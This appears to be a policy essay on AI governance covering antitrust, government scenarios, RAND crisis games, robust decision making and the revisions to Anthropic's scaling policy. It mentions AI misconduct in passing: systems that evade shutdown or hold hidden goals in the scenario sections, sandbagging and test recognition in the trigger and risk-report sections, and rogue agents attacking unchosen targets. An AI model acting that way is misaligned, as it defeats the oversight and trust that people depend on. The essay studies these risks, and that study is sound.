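The race model assumes that a safe victory does no harm beyond disappointing the losers. Many people who favour competition worry about what the winner would do next. A company or government with the only superintelligent AI could use it to escape elections, courts and competitors. In his principles, Altman warns against leaving such power to "a small handful of companies", though he heads one of them. The EU's top antitrust enforcer has argued that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI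 Competition Mitigates Risk*.

A single developer is also a single point of failure, because if it overlooks a flaw, nobody else has a comparable system that could help them notice it or limit the damage. This argument depends on takeoff speed. Five developers can check each other if their systems stay roughly equal for years, but if one pulls far ahead within weeks, the other four provide little protection.

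The trade-off is clearest in the debate over whether Western governments should merge their leading developers into one AGI project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would and should take charge of AGI development, partly because companies could not protect it from Chinese spies. A single project would also end the race between American companies and could use its lead to work on safety.

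Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought lean against a single national project in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They think its effects on security and racing are unclear, since it might push China to race harder and try harder to steal the results. They object mainly that it would concentrate power, because the companies would no longer check each other and the government would control the only project.

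The race model supports their doubt about racing. Suppose five American companies and one Chinese company compete, with *μ* at 1, hostility at 0.5 and everyone's skill known. The chance of disaster is 72%. Merging the American companies leaves two teams and lowers that chance to 42%. But if the merger alarmed China so much that hostility rose to 1, the chance would be 67%, so most of the benefit would be lost and the added danger of concentrated power would remain.

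A treaty that slows the leaders while many firms catch up, as in *AI 2040*, would avoid this choice, but companies can't create one by themselves.

### Five years for one case

Many forecasters expect AGI to arrive in less time than an antitrust case can take. In the Google search case, the court found an illegal monopoly nearly four years after the suit was filed and ordered a remedy about a year later. At that pace, a case filed against an AI company this month would produce a ruling in autumn 2030 and a remedy around autumn 2031. That remedy would come almost nine years before 2040, Ege Erdil's median date for full automation, but after Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field.

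An antitrust case can also take so long that the market changes before the court orders a remedy. OpenAI launched ChatGPT two years after the government sued Google and before the trial began. By the time the judge chose remedies, chatbots had become potential rivals to search engines, and he took this into account. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he restricted exclusive contracts and ordered it to share some data. That decision was probably sensible.

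Some antitrust tools work quickly. Courts can temporarily block a merger within months, and agencies can challenge an exclusive deal for chips before it has shut rivals out. Weakening a monopoly that already exists is much slower and may take five years. But antitrust law can immediately deter developers from agreeing to slow down together, because their lawyers can veto a conversation before any court has considered whether it is legal.

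### The FTC's consumer-protection inquiry

The FTC is also investigating Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law, not for monopoly or for agreeing to slow down. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The subpoenas reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

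Antitrust and consumer protection are easy to confuse because the same section of the FTC Act covers both. It prohibits unfair methods of competition as well as unfair or deceptive practices, and this inquiry falls under the second prohibition. Investigators therefore don't have to define a market or find an agreement between rivals. They can ask whether a single company misled its customers about safety or exposed them to unreasonable harm.

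This kind of inquiry could improve safety without reducing the number of developers. It could also lead companies to keep their public safety promises or to make fewer of them, since a broken promise can count as deception.

### What antitrust is worth on each trajectory

Antitrust enforcement is most useful if AI progress slows. A case that takes five years can still open a market to new firms, and AI systems would be too weak for a race between developers to be catastrophic. Exempting joint delays from antitrust law would prevent little harm, and companies could use the exemption to postpone expensive improvements together.

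If AI progress continues, governments have reason to block mergers and exclusive deals that would leave two or three companies in control, while allowing developers to share test results and agree on short delays for specific dangers. According to a talk summary by CSER, a Cambridge research centre, Haydn Belfield similarly argued that antitrust is useful across a range of scenarios and that companies can structure their cooperation to reduce the legal risk.

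In a takeoff, a new monopoly case would finish too late, and the ban on joint delays could do serious damage because each company would wait for another to stop first. Concentrated power is also most dangerous during a takeoff, so a government that permits a joint delay needs a faster check on the companies than a lawsuit. It could publish the notices with sensitive details removed, limit each delay to 90 days, and extend a delay only after inspectors confirm that the companies are not using their internal models to increase their lead.

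If Congress passed such an exemption and progress then slowed, customers might wait a few extra months for some products, and Congress could let the law expire. Waiting for clear evidence of a takeoff is riskier, because Congress may then act too slowly. When American companies feared that sharing information about cyberattacks could violate antitrust law, the antitrust agencies issued guidance in April 2014 to reassure them, but Congress took another 20 months to pass an exemption.

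## Testing the measures against the British government's scenarios

A government that doesn't know which path AI progress will take can check how each measure would do in several futures. The Government Office for Science wrote *AI Scenarios 2030* so that British officials could do this. Its scenarios leave out any response by the UK government, because officials can't test a policy against a future that already includes a policy response. The scenarios come without probabilities, so officials can't simply pick the measure with the best average result.

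### Six uncertainties and five futures

The office built its first set of scenarios in 2023 from five factors that were both important to AI's future and highly uncertain. It gave each factor two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Analysts discarded the implausible ones, and experts chose five of the remaining 13 by vote. For the 2026 set, the office separated job losses from adoption to make a sixth uncertainty, rewrote every scenario and added a more hopeful one, Augmented Growth. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty:

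| Scenario | Trajectory | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slowdown | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slowdown | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continued progress | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continued progress | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Takeoff | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

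A high score for distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and that open models are about as good as closed ones. A high score for security means that AI stays under human control and misuse does less damage. The scale covers only what the office considers plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means that AI is substantially more capable than the systems of mid-2026.

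### How the four measures would fare

The office doesn't judge particular measures, but its descriptions are detailed enough to suggest how the four would do.

The argument for openness and antitrust is strongest in the Slow Burn scenario. Investors lose patience in 2028, many start-ups collapse and the large technology companies survive. An antitrust case would have time to finish, and published model weights would help the firms that remain. Defenders mostly keep pace with attackers, so strict controls would prevent little harm.

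Open Frontier has the same capability score but is much more dangerous. Open models have nearly caught up with closed ones, and attackers generally outpace defenders. Criminal groups run automated hacking campaigns that last for weeks, and operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources and evade shutdown. This scenario counts against the view that publishing weights is safe as long as progress is slow, because even in a slowdown, as the office defines it, AI outperforms experts at cybersecurity and writes nearly all code. Restricting British developers would do little to help, since most of the world outside the United States and Europe uses Chinese systems by default.

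In Augmented Growth, dangerous incidents have pushed developers to improve safety, and allied countries share standards for the most capable systems. Staged deployment suits this scenario well, because AI generally behaves as intended and people still review most of its work. Verification is the weak point, because governments increasingly suspect that some countries are evading the standards, and domestic testing would not show whether they are.

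In Transformation Economy, AI is equally capable, but two American companies control nearly the whole market and open models are about 18 months behind. Antitrust is the most relevant of the four measures here. But the worst job losses come suddenly from 2029, so a five-year antitrust case would have to start years before the damage was visible, and a British court would struggle to break up an American company. Half of the workers whom AI replaces don't find new jobs, and none of the four measures deals with that directly.

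Take-Off is the hardest test for staged deployment, because the United States already practises a version of it. A partnership between the US government and the leading companies keeps the best systems to itself. It gives allies limited access several months later, and the public several months after that. Developers have also stopped publishing weights. These measures don't help, because the leading system developed hidden goals in training and already controls critical systems. Its misbehaviour looks like a series of isolated incidents, and each fix appears to work. Strict controls could help only if they applied to the American and Chinese projects before 2029, and Britain does not have the power to impose them.

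### The OECD's scenarios and CFG's

The OECD's four scenarios have no probabilities either, and the experts it consulted had little confidence in their predictions. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, using nine indicators such as language, creativity and physical manipulation. An official could use them to decide which jobs to worry about, but they don't distinguish a secure slowdown like Slow Burn from a dangerous one like Open Frontier.

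The similarity between the British and OECD scenarios is weak evidence that either set is right, because Hamish Hobbs drafted the OECD paper and also advised on the British report. The two documents describe the robots in their takeoff scenarios in almost the same words. They differ most at the low end, where the OECD includes a plateau at roughly the level of AI in late 2025 and the British report does not. AI has since passed that level, most obviously in mathematics, so the OECD's lowest scenario is already out of date.

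*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ in how fast AI progresses and how far a single actor dominates development, though CFG says it has not defined these two scales precisely. The endings make the set especially useful for testing policies because they show how one event can change a policy's value.

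In the Plateau scenario, progress slows in 2026 and Europe builds on open models. The leading company then gambles on one last enormous training run. In one ending the run disappoints, and by 2029 cheap, open AI is an ordinary tool that most people can use. In the other it succeeds, and four months later a rival publishes the weights of a similar model with safeguards meant to resist retraining. A research collective breaks the safeguards in December 2027, and a wave of automated hacking follows. Governments ban the publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but they can't recall the copies already in circulation. Small businesses pay closed-model companies for protection, so open models haven't reduced those companies' power either.

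The governments in the second ending had defensible reasons for leaving open models alone. Public services relied on these models to keep sensitive data at home, and officials thought the breakthrough was an isolated success. The story is fiction, and CFG chose its events to provoke thought, but a sensible government could make the same mistake after several quiet years.

### What players did in RAND's crises

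RAND has tried to find out how people would choose under pressure. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, 10 to 16 players discuss a crisis for two hours, usually playing the US president's senior security advisers. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs, each using one of nine scenarios, and more than 1,400 player hours. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, the number of runs is now in the hundreds.

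One scenario begins with intelligence that China will spend $200 billion to build AGI within twelve months. An American company then announces that it has already reached AGI and asks the US government for help. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of this scenario. Players often wanted to speed up American companies with investment and looser energy rules, neither of which is among the four measures. As in RAND's 2024 war games, how far players would go depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who expected the first country with AGI to keep its advantage favoured aggressive action, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

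In another scenario, somebody takes over vehicles, drones and utilities and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, investigators find that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible and are spreading through networks worldwide. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) found that players wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. They would treat an attack by China as an act of war and prepare for a clash over Taiwan, but if the AI had acted alone, they would need China's help to lock down networks.

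Players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres. But they doubted that the government could shut down selected machines without shutting down everything, and they had no plan for working with the companies that ran the machines.

In a third scenario, the accidental release of a virus that AI helped design causes a pandemic. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants. Players disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Their top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would be useful under either approach.

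These exercises can't show which response would have worked, because nobody can observe the consequences. The players weren't a representative sample of decision-makers either. Of the 50 people in the four runs with rogue AI agents, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, and 17 were current or former officials. The exercises are better evidence of what a government would lack in a crisis. Smith and colleagues expect American policy on AGI to develop mostly through crises, and their players kept asking for things that take years to build, such as a staff able to analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly.

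### Robust Decision Making

RAND also developed a systematic way to test plans against many futures, called Robust Decision Making (RDM). Analysts usually predict the future and then look for the best plan for it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe doing this backwards:

1. Officials and analysts agree on goals, on the plans to consider and on what they are uncertain about.
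2. Analysts run computer models hundreds or thousands of times to see how a plan does under different assumptions.
3. They look for the conditions that separate the futures where the plan fails from those where it succeeds.
4. Officials revise the plan to deal with those conditions, decide whether the improvement is worth its cost, and test again.

In 2007 RAND used RDM to test the long-term plan of a water agency in Southern California, which had left out climate change. The plan failed in about 120 of 200 simulated futures, meaning that it cost at least 20% more than originally estimated. Three conditions led to high costs when combined but caused little trouble alone: at least 10% less rain, less water soaking into the ground, and a larger climate effect on imported water than the agency expected.

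RAND then tested a version with the same early investments in which the agency would also compare supply with demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. This version failed in only about 30 futures. The agency adopted it with some extra recycling and storage, which reduced the failures to 25. Most of the improvement came from the conditional policy, which required no extra investment at the start.

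That is encouraging, but water is an easy case. Rainfall and population change slowly enough for a check every five years, and the agency could measure and fix the gap by itself. An AI takeoff could begin and end between two checks. No model of AI progress is as reliable as a model of a river basin, so analysts would have to run many rough models that contradict each other. This handicaps RDM less than forecasting, because the aim of RDM is to find out where a plan fails. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that analysis based on predictions can undermine public trust when the future is this uncertain.

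### An invented example

The payoffs below are invented, but they show how the method would apply to the four measures. Higher numbers are better.

| Policy | Slowdown | Continued progress | Takeoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open research with antitrust | 10 | 6 | −20 | 28 |
| Staged deployment | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Strict controls | 3 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Staged deployment with strict controls held ready | 7 | 8 | 6 | 3 |

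In a takeoff, for example, the best policy gets 8 and openness gets −20, so openness has a regret of 28.

An analyst could arrive at the bottom row by testing and revising. Openness does very well unless there is a takeoff, when it fails badly. Staged deployment loses 2 points in a slowdown and avoids most of that failure, but it is still far from the best policy in a takeoff. Strict controls solve that problem but lose 7 points in a slowdown. The natural revision is to deploy in stages and prepare the controls without imposing them. Preparing the controls loses a point in a slowdown, and starting them late loses 2 in a takeoff.

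Probabilities can still help. Suppose only a slowdown and a takeoff are possible, and *p* is the probability of a takeoff. Openness is then worth 10 − 30*p* on average and strict controls are worth 3 + 5*p*, so strict controls are better once *p* is above 20%. With all four policies available, openness is best below about 9%, staged deployment from 9% to 14%, controls held ready from 14% to 67%, and immediate strict controls above that. Ege Erdil puts the probability of a software-only singularity at 10–20% and Daniel Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%, but much of both ranges falls between 14% and 67%, where the best policy is the same. When both estimates fall in that band, officials don't have to settle the disagreement before they act.

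The bottom row depends on a trigger, the event or measurement that brings the controls into force. It could fail because a developer hides its results, because an AI system performs badly on purpose in a test, or because ministers hesitate. Suppose a missed trigger turns the takeoff payoff from 6 into −20, and *m* is the chance of a miss. The average payoff in a takeoff is then 6 − 26*m*, and the regret is

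8 − (6 − 26*m*) = 2 + 26*m*.

This exceeds 7, the largest regret of strict controls, once *m* is above about 19%. By this standard, officials who expect to miss one takeoff in five should impose the controls at once.

False alarms do much less harm than misses. If a false alarm brought in strict controls during a slowdown, the payoff would drop from 7 to 3, so even constant false alarms would leave the government no worse off than if it had imposed the controls from the start. That is a reason to choose a sensitive trigger. But after several false alarms, officials may ignore a real one, so a sensitive trigger could also cause misses.

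### Is robustness a sound rule?

In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) question the principle behind RDM. Its developers recommend "robust satisficing", which means choosing the option that does acceptably well across the widest range of futures. This is attractive because the best plan under one estimate of the probabilities may be disastrous under another that the evidence also allows. But finding "the widest range" requires a way to measure ranges. Counting futures and giving each the same weight looks very much like assigning them equal probabilities, which deep uncertainty was supposed to rule out.

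The invented payoffs show that this is a practical problem too. If each of the three trajectories counts equally, staged deployment and strict controls tie at an average of about 5.3. If each of the five British scenarios counts equally and has the payoff of its trajectory, staged deployment averages 6.4 and strict controls average 4.8. The result changes only because the office wrote two scenarios about a slowdown and one about a takeoff.

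An analyst could try to avoid this by comparing sets of probabilities instead of sets of futures. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of danger at 2% and another at 40%. An official who gives them equal weight is in effect back to using a single probability, 21%. A defender of robustness could reply that the two figures together represent one imprecise opinion, rather than rival guesses at a true probability, and that weighting them is not the same as assigning probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how persuasive this reply is. They also point out that it doesn't work for counting futures, because exactly one future will happen.

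Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why a government should settle for an acceptable result rather than look for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon recommended settling when searching further takes too much effort, but that doesn't explain why officials should settle when they already have all the options in front of them. Taken literally, the rule would even allow them to choose a policy that was worse than another in every future, as long as both were acceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating acceptability as a minimum requirement and choosing among the policies that meet it on other grounds.

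Their best argument for settling is an analogy with elections. Suppose each plausible set of probabilities is a voter. If 60% of the voters prefer a carbon tax combined with subsidies and 40% prefer a tax alone, the combination wins. But if there are two versions of the combination and its supporters split evenly between them, each version gets 30% and the tax alone wins with 40%. Staged deployment could lose in the same way if an agency listed a three-month and a six-month version separately. Settling avoids this problem because voters can approve every option that meets a standard, so similar options don't take votes from each other.

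This works only if the standard is fixed, but RDM analysts usually define an acceptable result by its regret, which depends on the other options on the list. Without the bottom row of the invented table, the largest regret is 7 for strict controls and 8 for staged deployment. Suppose the list also included a proposal to pay companies to publish their best models' weights, with payoffs of 12, 6 and −40. No cautious official would choose it, but it would raise the best result in a slowdown to 12. The largest regret of strict controls would then be 9, while that of staged deployment would stay at 8, reversing their order. An advocate who understood this could add extreme proposals to the list on purpose.

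Regret also does not reflect a disaster that no policy could prevent. If every policy scored −20 in a takeoff, each would have zero regret there. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer an absolute threshold for catastrophic risks, which seems right for AI. If the government requires a score of at least 5 in every future, only staged deployment with controls held ready passes. No policy passes if the minimum is 7, so someone still has to choose the threshold and justify it.

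Mogensen and Thorstad don't reject robustness, but they think its developers need to explain it better and note that it is too new to have a track record in long-term policy. In the invented example, controls held ready rank first whether the measures are judged by largest regret, by either average, or by a threshold of 5 or 6. The choice of rule therefore matters less there than whether the trigger for those controls works.

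### Which futures go into the test

Any of these rules can give a bad answer if the analyst leaves out a future that matters. Britain's Department of Health and Social Care, for example, assumed highly capable AI when it adapted the British scenarios, keeping Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off and dropping both slowdowns. This may be sensible for planning hospital services, but it would change the answer about AI governance. Without the slowdown column of the invented table, the largest regret of strict controls falls from 7 to 3. Strict controls then become preferable to controls held ready once the chance of a missed trigger exceeds about 4%, instead of 19%. An agency that dropped the takeoff column instead would find openness and staged deployment tied for first.

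The full British set also has gaps. Its only takeoff involves badly misaligned AI, so it can't be used to test how much benefit strict controls would forgo if alignment turned out to be easy. That is half of the question the grid of timelines and alignment difficulty was meant to answer. Suppose a safe takeoff were worth 20 under staged deployment and 8 under strict controls. Strict controls would then have a regret of at least 12, and staged deployment would be the safer choice.

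The Government Office for Science acknowledges another gap in its scenarios, which generally assume that more capable AI leads to more adoption. It accepts that high capability could exist alongside low adoption, which is close to the future that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The scenarios also stop at 2030. In brief remarks about the following decade, the office warns that a slowdown could leave institutions unprepared for a sudden breakthrough. A test that ended in 2030 would miss such a breakthrough, so a government that had dismissed its inspectors after several quiet years would still look successful.

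Leaving out the government's own reaction can matter just as much. In 2007, when the US Congress was deciding whether to renew federal terrorism insurance, the Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. They had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. Lempert and colleagues report that RAND varied 17 assumptions, including that one, over thousands of model runs and found that renewal saved taxpayers money at almost any level of compensation above zero.

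British officials could make a similar mistake if they used the scenarios without adding the government response they leave out. A government that had prepared nothing would still try to impose controls during a takeoff. If it had more than about a 17% chance of raising the payoff of staged deployment from 0 to 6, the largest regret for staged deployment would fall below 7, the largest regret for strict controls. The case for controls today is therefore weaker if ministers can improvise, but RAND's players were not confident that ministers could.

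A missed trigger raises the same difficulty for controls held ready. The 19% threshold treats a miss as happening in a certain share of takeoffs. An analyst who refused to use probabilities would have to list "takeoff with a missed trigger" as a separate future. Holding controls ready would then have a largest regret of 28, the same as openness, however unlikely the miss was. Ignoring the possibility would make the policy look better than it is, so officials need at least a rough estimate of how often triggers fail. The record of real triggers, such as those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a better source for that estimate than a scenario.

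## A company's conditional promise: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has used triggers of its own since September 2023, long enough to show where they tend to fail. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), which Holden Karnofsky wrote as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the pattern they follow. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready.

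The developer could use the capability and test from the earlier open-weights example. The capability would be guiding novices through growing a pathogen, and the test would be a supervised exercise with a harmless microbe. The developer also needs a list of safeguards, perhaps filters that users can't easily get around and protection against theft of the weights. If a model reaches the threshold before the filters work, the developer stops until they do.

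People who disagree about timelines can accept the same conditional promise. Someone who expects a model that meets its condition next year gets protection when the model arrives, and someone who doesn't expect one before 2050 thinks the promise will impose almost no burden until then. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed six capabilities that might deserve this kind of preparation.

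The two still have to agree on which safeguards are good enough, and the answer depends on how hard alignment is. A filter on biological questions can stop a malicious customer, but it does little to stop a model that pursues harmful goals of its own.

### The 2023 promise and its revisions

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. When it announced the policy's latest revision, Anthropic (2026) said it had defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely blank, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. It had also promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

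Anthropic hoped that rivals would copy the policy, and that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments to act. It also expected that by the time models reached the highest levels, governments would help with safeguards that no company could build alone. The first hope partly came true when OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

The changelogs in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and its later versions, together with the company's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, show how often the terms changed:

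| Date | Version | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Safety levels, and a promise to pause if safeguards aren't ready |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Anthropic must argue that a model is well below a threshold, instead of relying on tests fixed in advance |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Anthropic drops its promise to define the next level's tests by the time it builds models at the current level |
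| May 2025 | 2.2 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Anthropic drops its unilateral promise to pause |
| April to July 2026 | 3.1 to 3.4 | New thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons |

Some of these changes were improvements. Version 2.0 put the burden of proof on those claiming that a model is safe, which matters a great deal when tests are inconclusive. Version 2.1 is harder to defend, since an if-then commitment is useful mainly because the developer fixes the condition before it knows how hard the commitment will be to keep.

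Version 2.2 narrowed the level 3 standard and took effect eight days before Anthropic first had to apply that standard. The company reasoned that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting around its filters, while only a few employees could steal the weights. That may well be right, but Anthropic will have trouble convincing outsiders that the timing was a coincidence.

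### Measuring the threshold

In May 2025, when Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4, it had not established that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon, but it could not rule this out. It therefore activated level 3, which meant tighter security and programs, called classifiers, that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content.

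By February 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that are quick and easy to run, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the results did not show that the risk was high, because a model that passes a written test may still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory to find out, but those results were ambiguous too. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

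This problem, which staged public trials share, gets worse as AI progress speeds up. A trigger that depends on slow experiments works best when progress slows, but that is also when it is least needed.

The threshold for AI research is hard to measure for a different reason. In version 3.0, Anthropic set it at a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. The doubling in speed that METR found at Anthropic doesn't show whether this threshold was met, because METR compared the company with itself a year earlier, and the well-scoped tasks it looked at are only part of research. Anthropic had also changed the threshold by August.

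Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a November Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, so at least one condition besides the 2025 one may now be in force.

All these measurements depend on models showing what they can do. In its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic lists limitations of its assessment, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden capabilities.

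### Deciding under ambiguity

Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to apply its level 3 safeguards was right on the evidence it had, and it shows that a developer can act on a trigger without proof that the trigger has been met. But the decision was a fairly easy one. Anthropic says it was able to apply the safeguards on its own and at reasonable cost.

Suppose that missing a real danger does 100 units of harm, and that a safeguard would prevent all of it. If the safeguard is a set of filters with a burden of 1 unit, it is worth using whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. If it is a long pause with a burden of 50 units, the chance has to be above 50%. A company that can't tell whether the chance is 5% or 40% should switch on the filters but not pause, whichever is right. Ambiguity about the danger can therefore prevent a company from triggering a burdensome safeguard, but has little effect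 on whether it triggers a light one.

Under version 3.0, this judgement falls to a member of Anthropic's staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions based on the company's own risk assessments. The officer and the chief executive propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust. Anthropic does not have to publish a new version until the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning.

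The people who decide whether to stop also have a lot to lose by stopping. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that it raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

Version 3.0 added some outside scrutiny. Anthropic has to publish a risk report every three to six months. If a report covers a model above the AI research threshold and the public version omits important information, an independent reviewer must see a nearly complete copy. The reviewer can criticise the company's reasoning in public but can't stop a release.

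### Keeping the promise when rivals have made none

Anthropic gave three reasons for dropping the unilateral pause in February 2026. First, ambiguous test results were weak grounds for action by the whole industry. Second, the American government had come to care more about competitiveness than about safety rules. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some safeguards at the higher levels, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which RAND had described as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined levels 4 and 5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

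These reasons stem from a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. In the example above, suppose rivals continue regardless, so a pause that costs 50 prevents only 10 of the 100 units of harm. The pause is then not worthwhile even if danger is certain.

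The company now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks every developer should do. It still promises to delay a model above the AI research threshold in two situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Every competitor with such a model is careful.** Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

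Neither promise applies in the most likely case, a close race with one careless competitor. The first promise also stops applying just when waiting would become a serious disadvantage. Both are still conditional policies, but the conditions now include the behaviour of companies that Anthropic does not control.

Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions specifically warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But he conceded that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before the condition was met, as its own rules allowed. It therefore probably did not break the promise, although the result was the same for anyone relying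 on it.

Softer promises may be easier to keep. Version 3.0 requires a public list of safety goals that Anthropic grades itself on. One goal was to develop an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters that worked at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 deadline. The work is useful, but it couldn't have given rivals much of an advantage over Anthropic, so it doesn't show whether the company would keep a promise that did.

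### The critics' case

Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* noted that the February revision came out on the same day as reports that the US defence secretary was pressing Anthropic to give the military unrestricted access to its models. The revision, version 3.0, is a complete rewrite with a detailed rationale, so the company is unlikely to have produced it in response to a few days of pressure, even though the timing looks bad.

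Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a different criticism. She argues in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that the policy had focused on future catastrophes from the start and neglected present harms such as ordinary chatbot errors. In her view, restoring the pause would not fix this problem.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that the whole industry has already failed. If people in 2020 had written down the conditions for a pause, they would probably have included AI that appears deceptive or pretends to be aligned. Models have since done such things, or come close, and nobody paused. The argument is somewhat unfair, because some of these behaviours appeared in tests designed to provoke them, and an early list may have set the threshold too low. Still, there is a real danger that developers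 get used to each new capability and decide afterwards that the threshold should have been higher.

The best-known attack came on 18 November 2026, the day before the company went public. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and of using its safety reputation to attract investors and staff after it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The statement concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed it within a week.

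The signatories want very different things. Nate Soares of MIRI favours a halt, while Guillaume Verdon, called Beff Jezos (his online name) in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), is a leading advocate of faster development. They can agree that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its image without agreeing on what it should do instead. Some signatories run or helped found other AI companies.

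Anthropic announced the February revision with a long explanation, so "quietly" doesn't describe it. The word fits the 2025 changes better. The main charge remains strong even if Anthropic followed the exact wording of its policy, because investors and employees heard a firmer promise than the company had made.

### Six weeks, or two to three days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that led to the antitrust lawsuit, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack. He wrote that "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee.

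In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided that these models needed better alignment and better protection for their weights. No incident prompted the delay, according to the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models while its safeguards catch up.

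As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares this delay to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving in fog near the Grand Canyon.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates for these steps. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also gives estimates, but it uses the same project's takeoff model, so its results are not an independent check.

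| Step | Milestone | Modelled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
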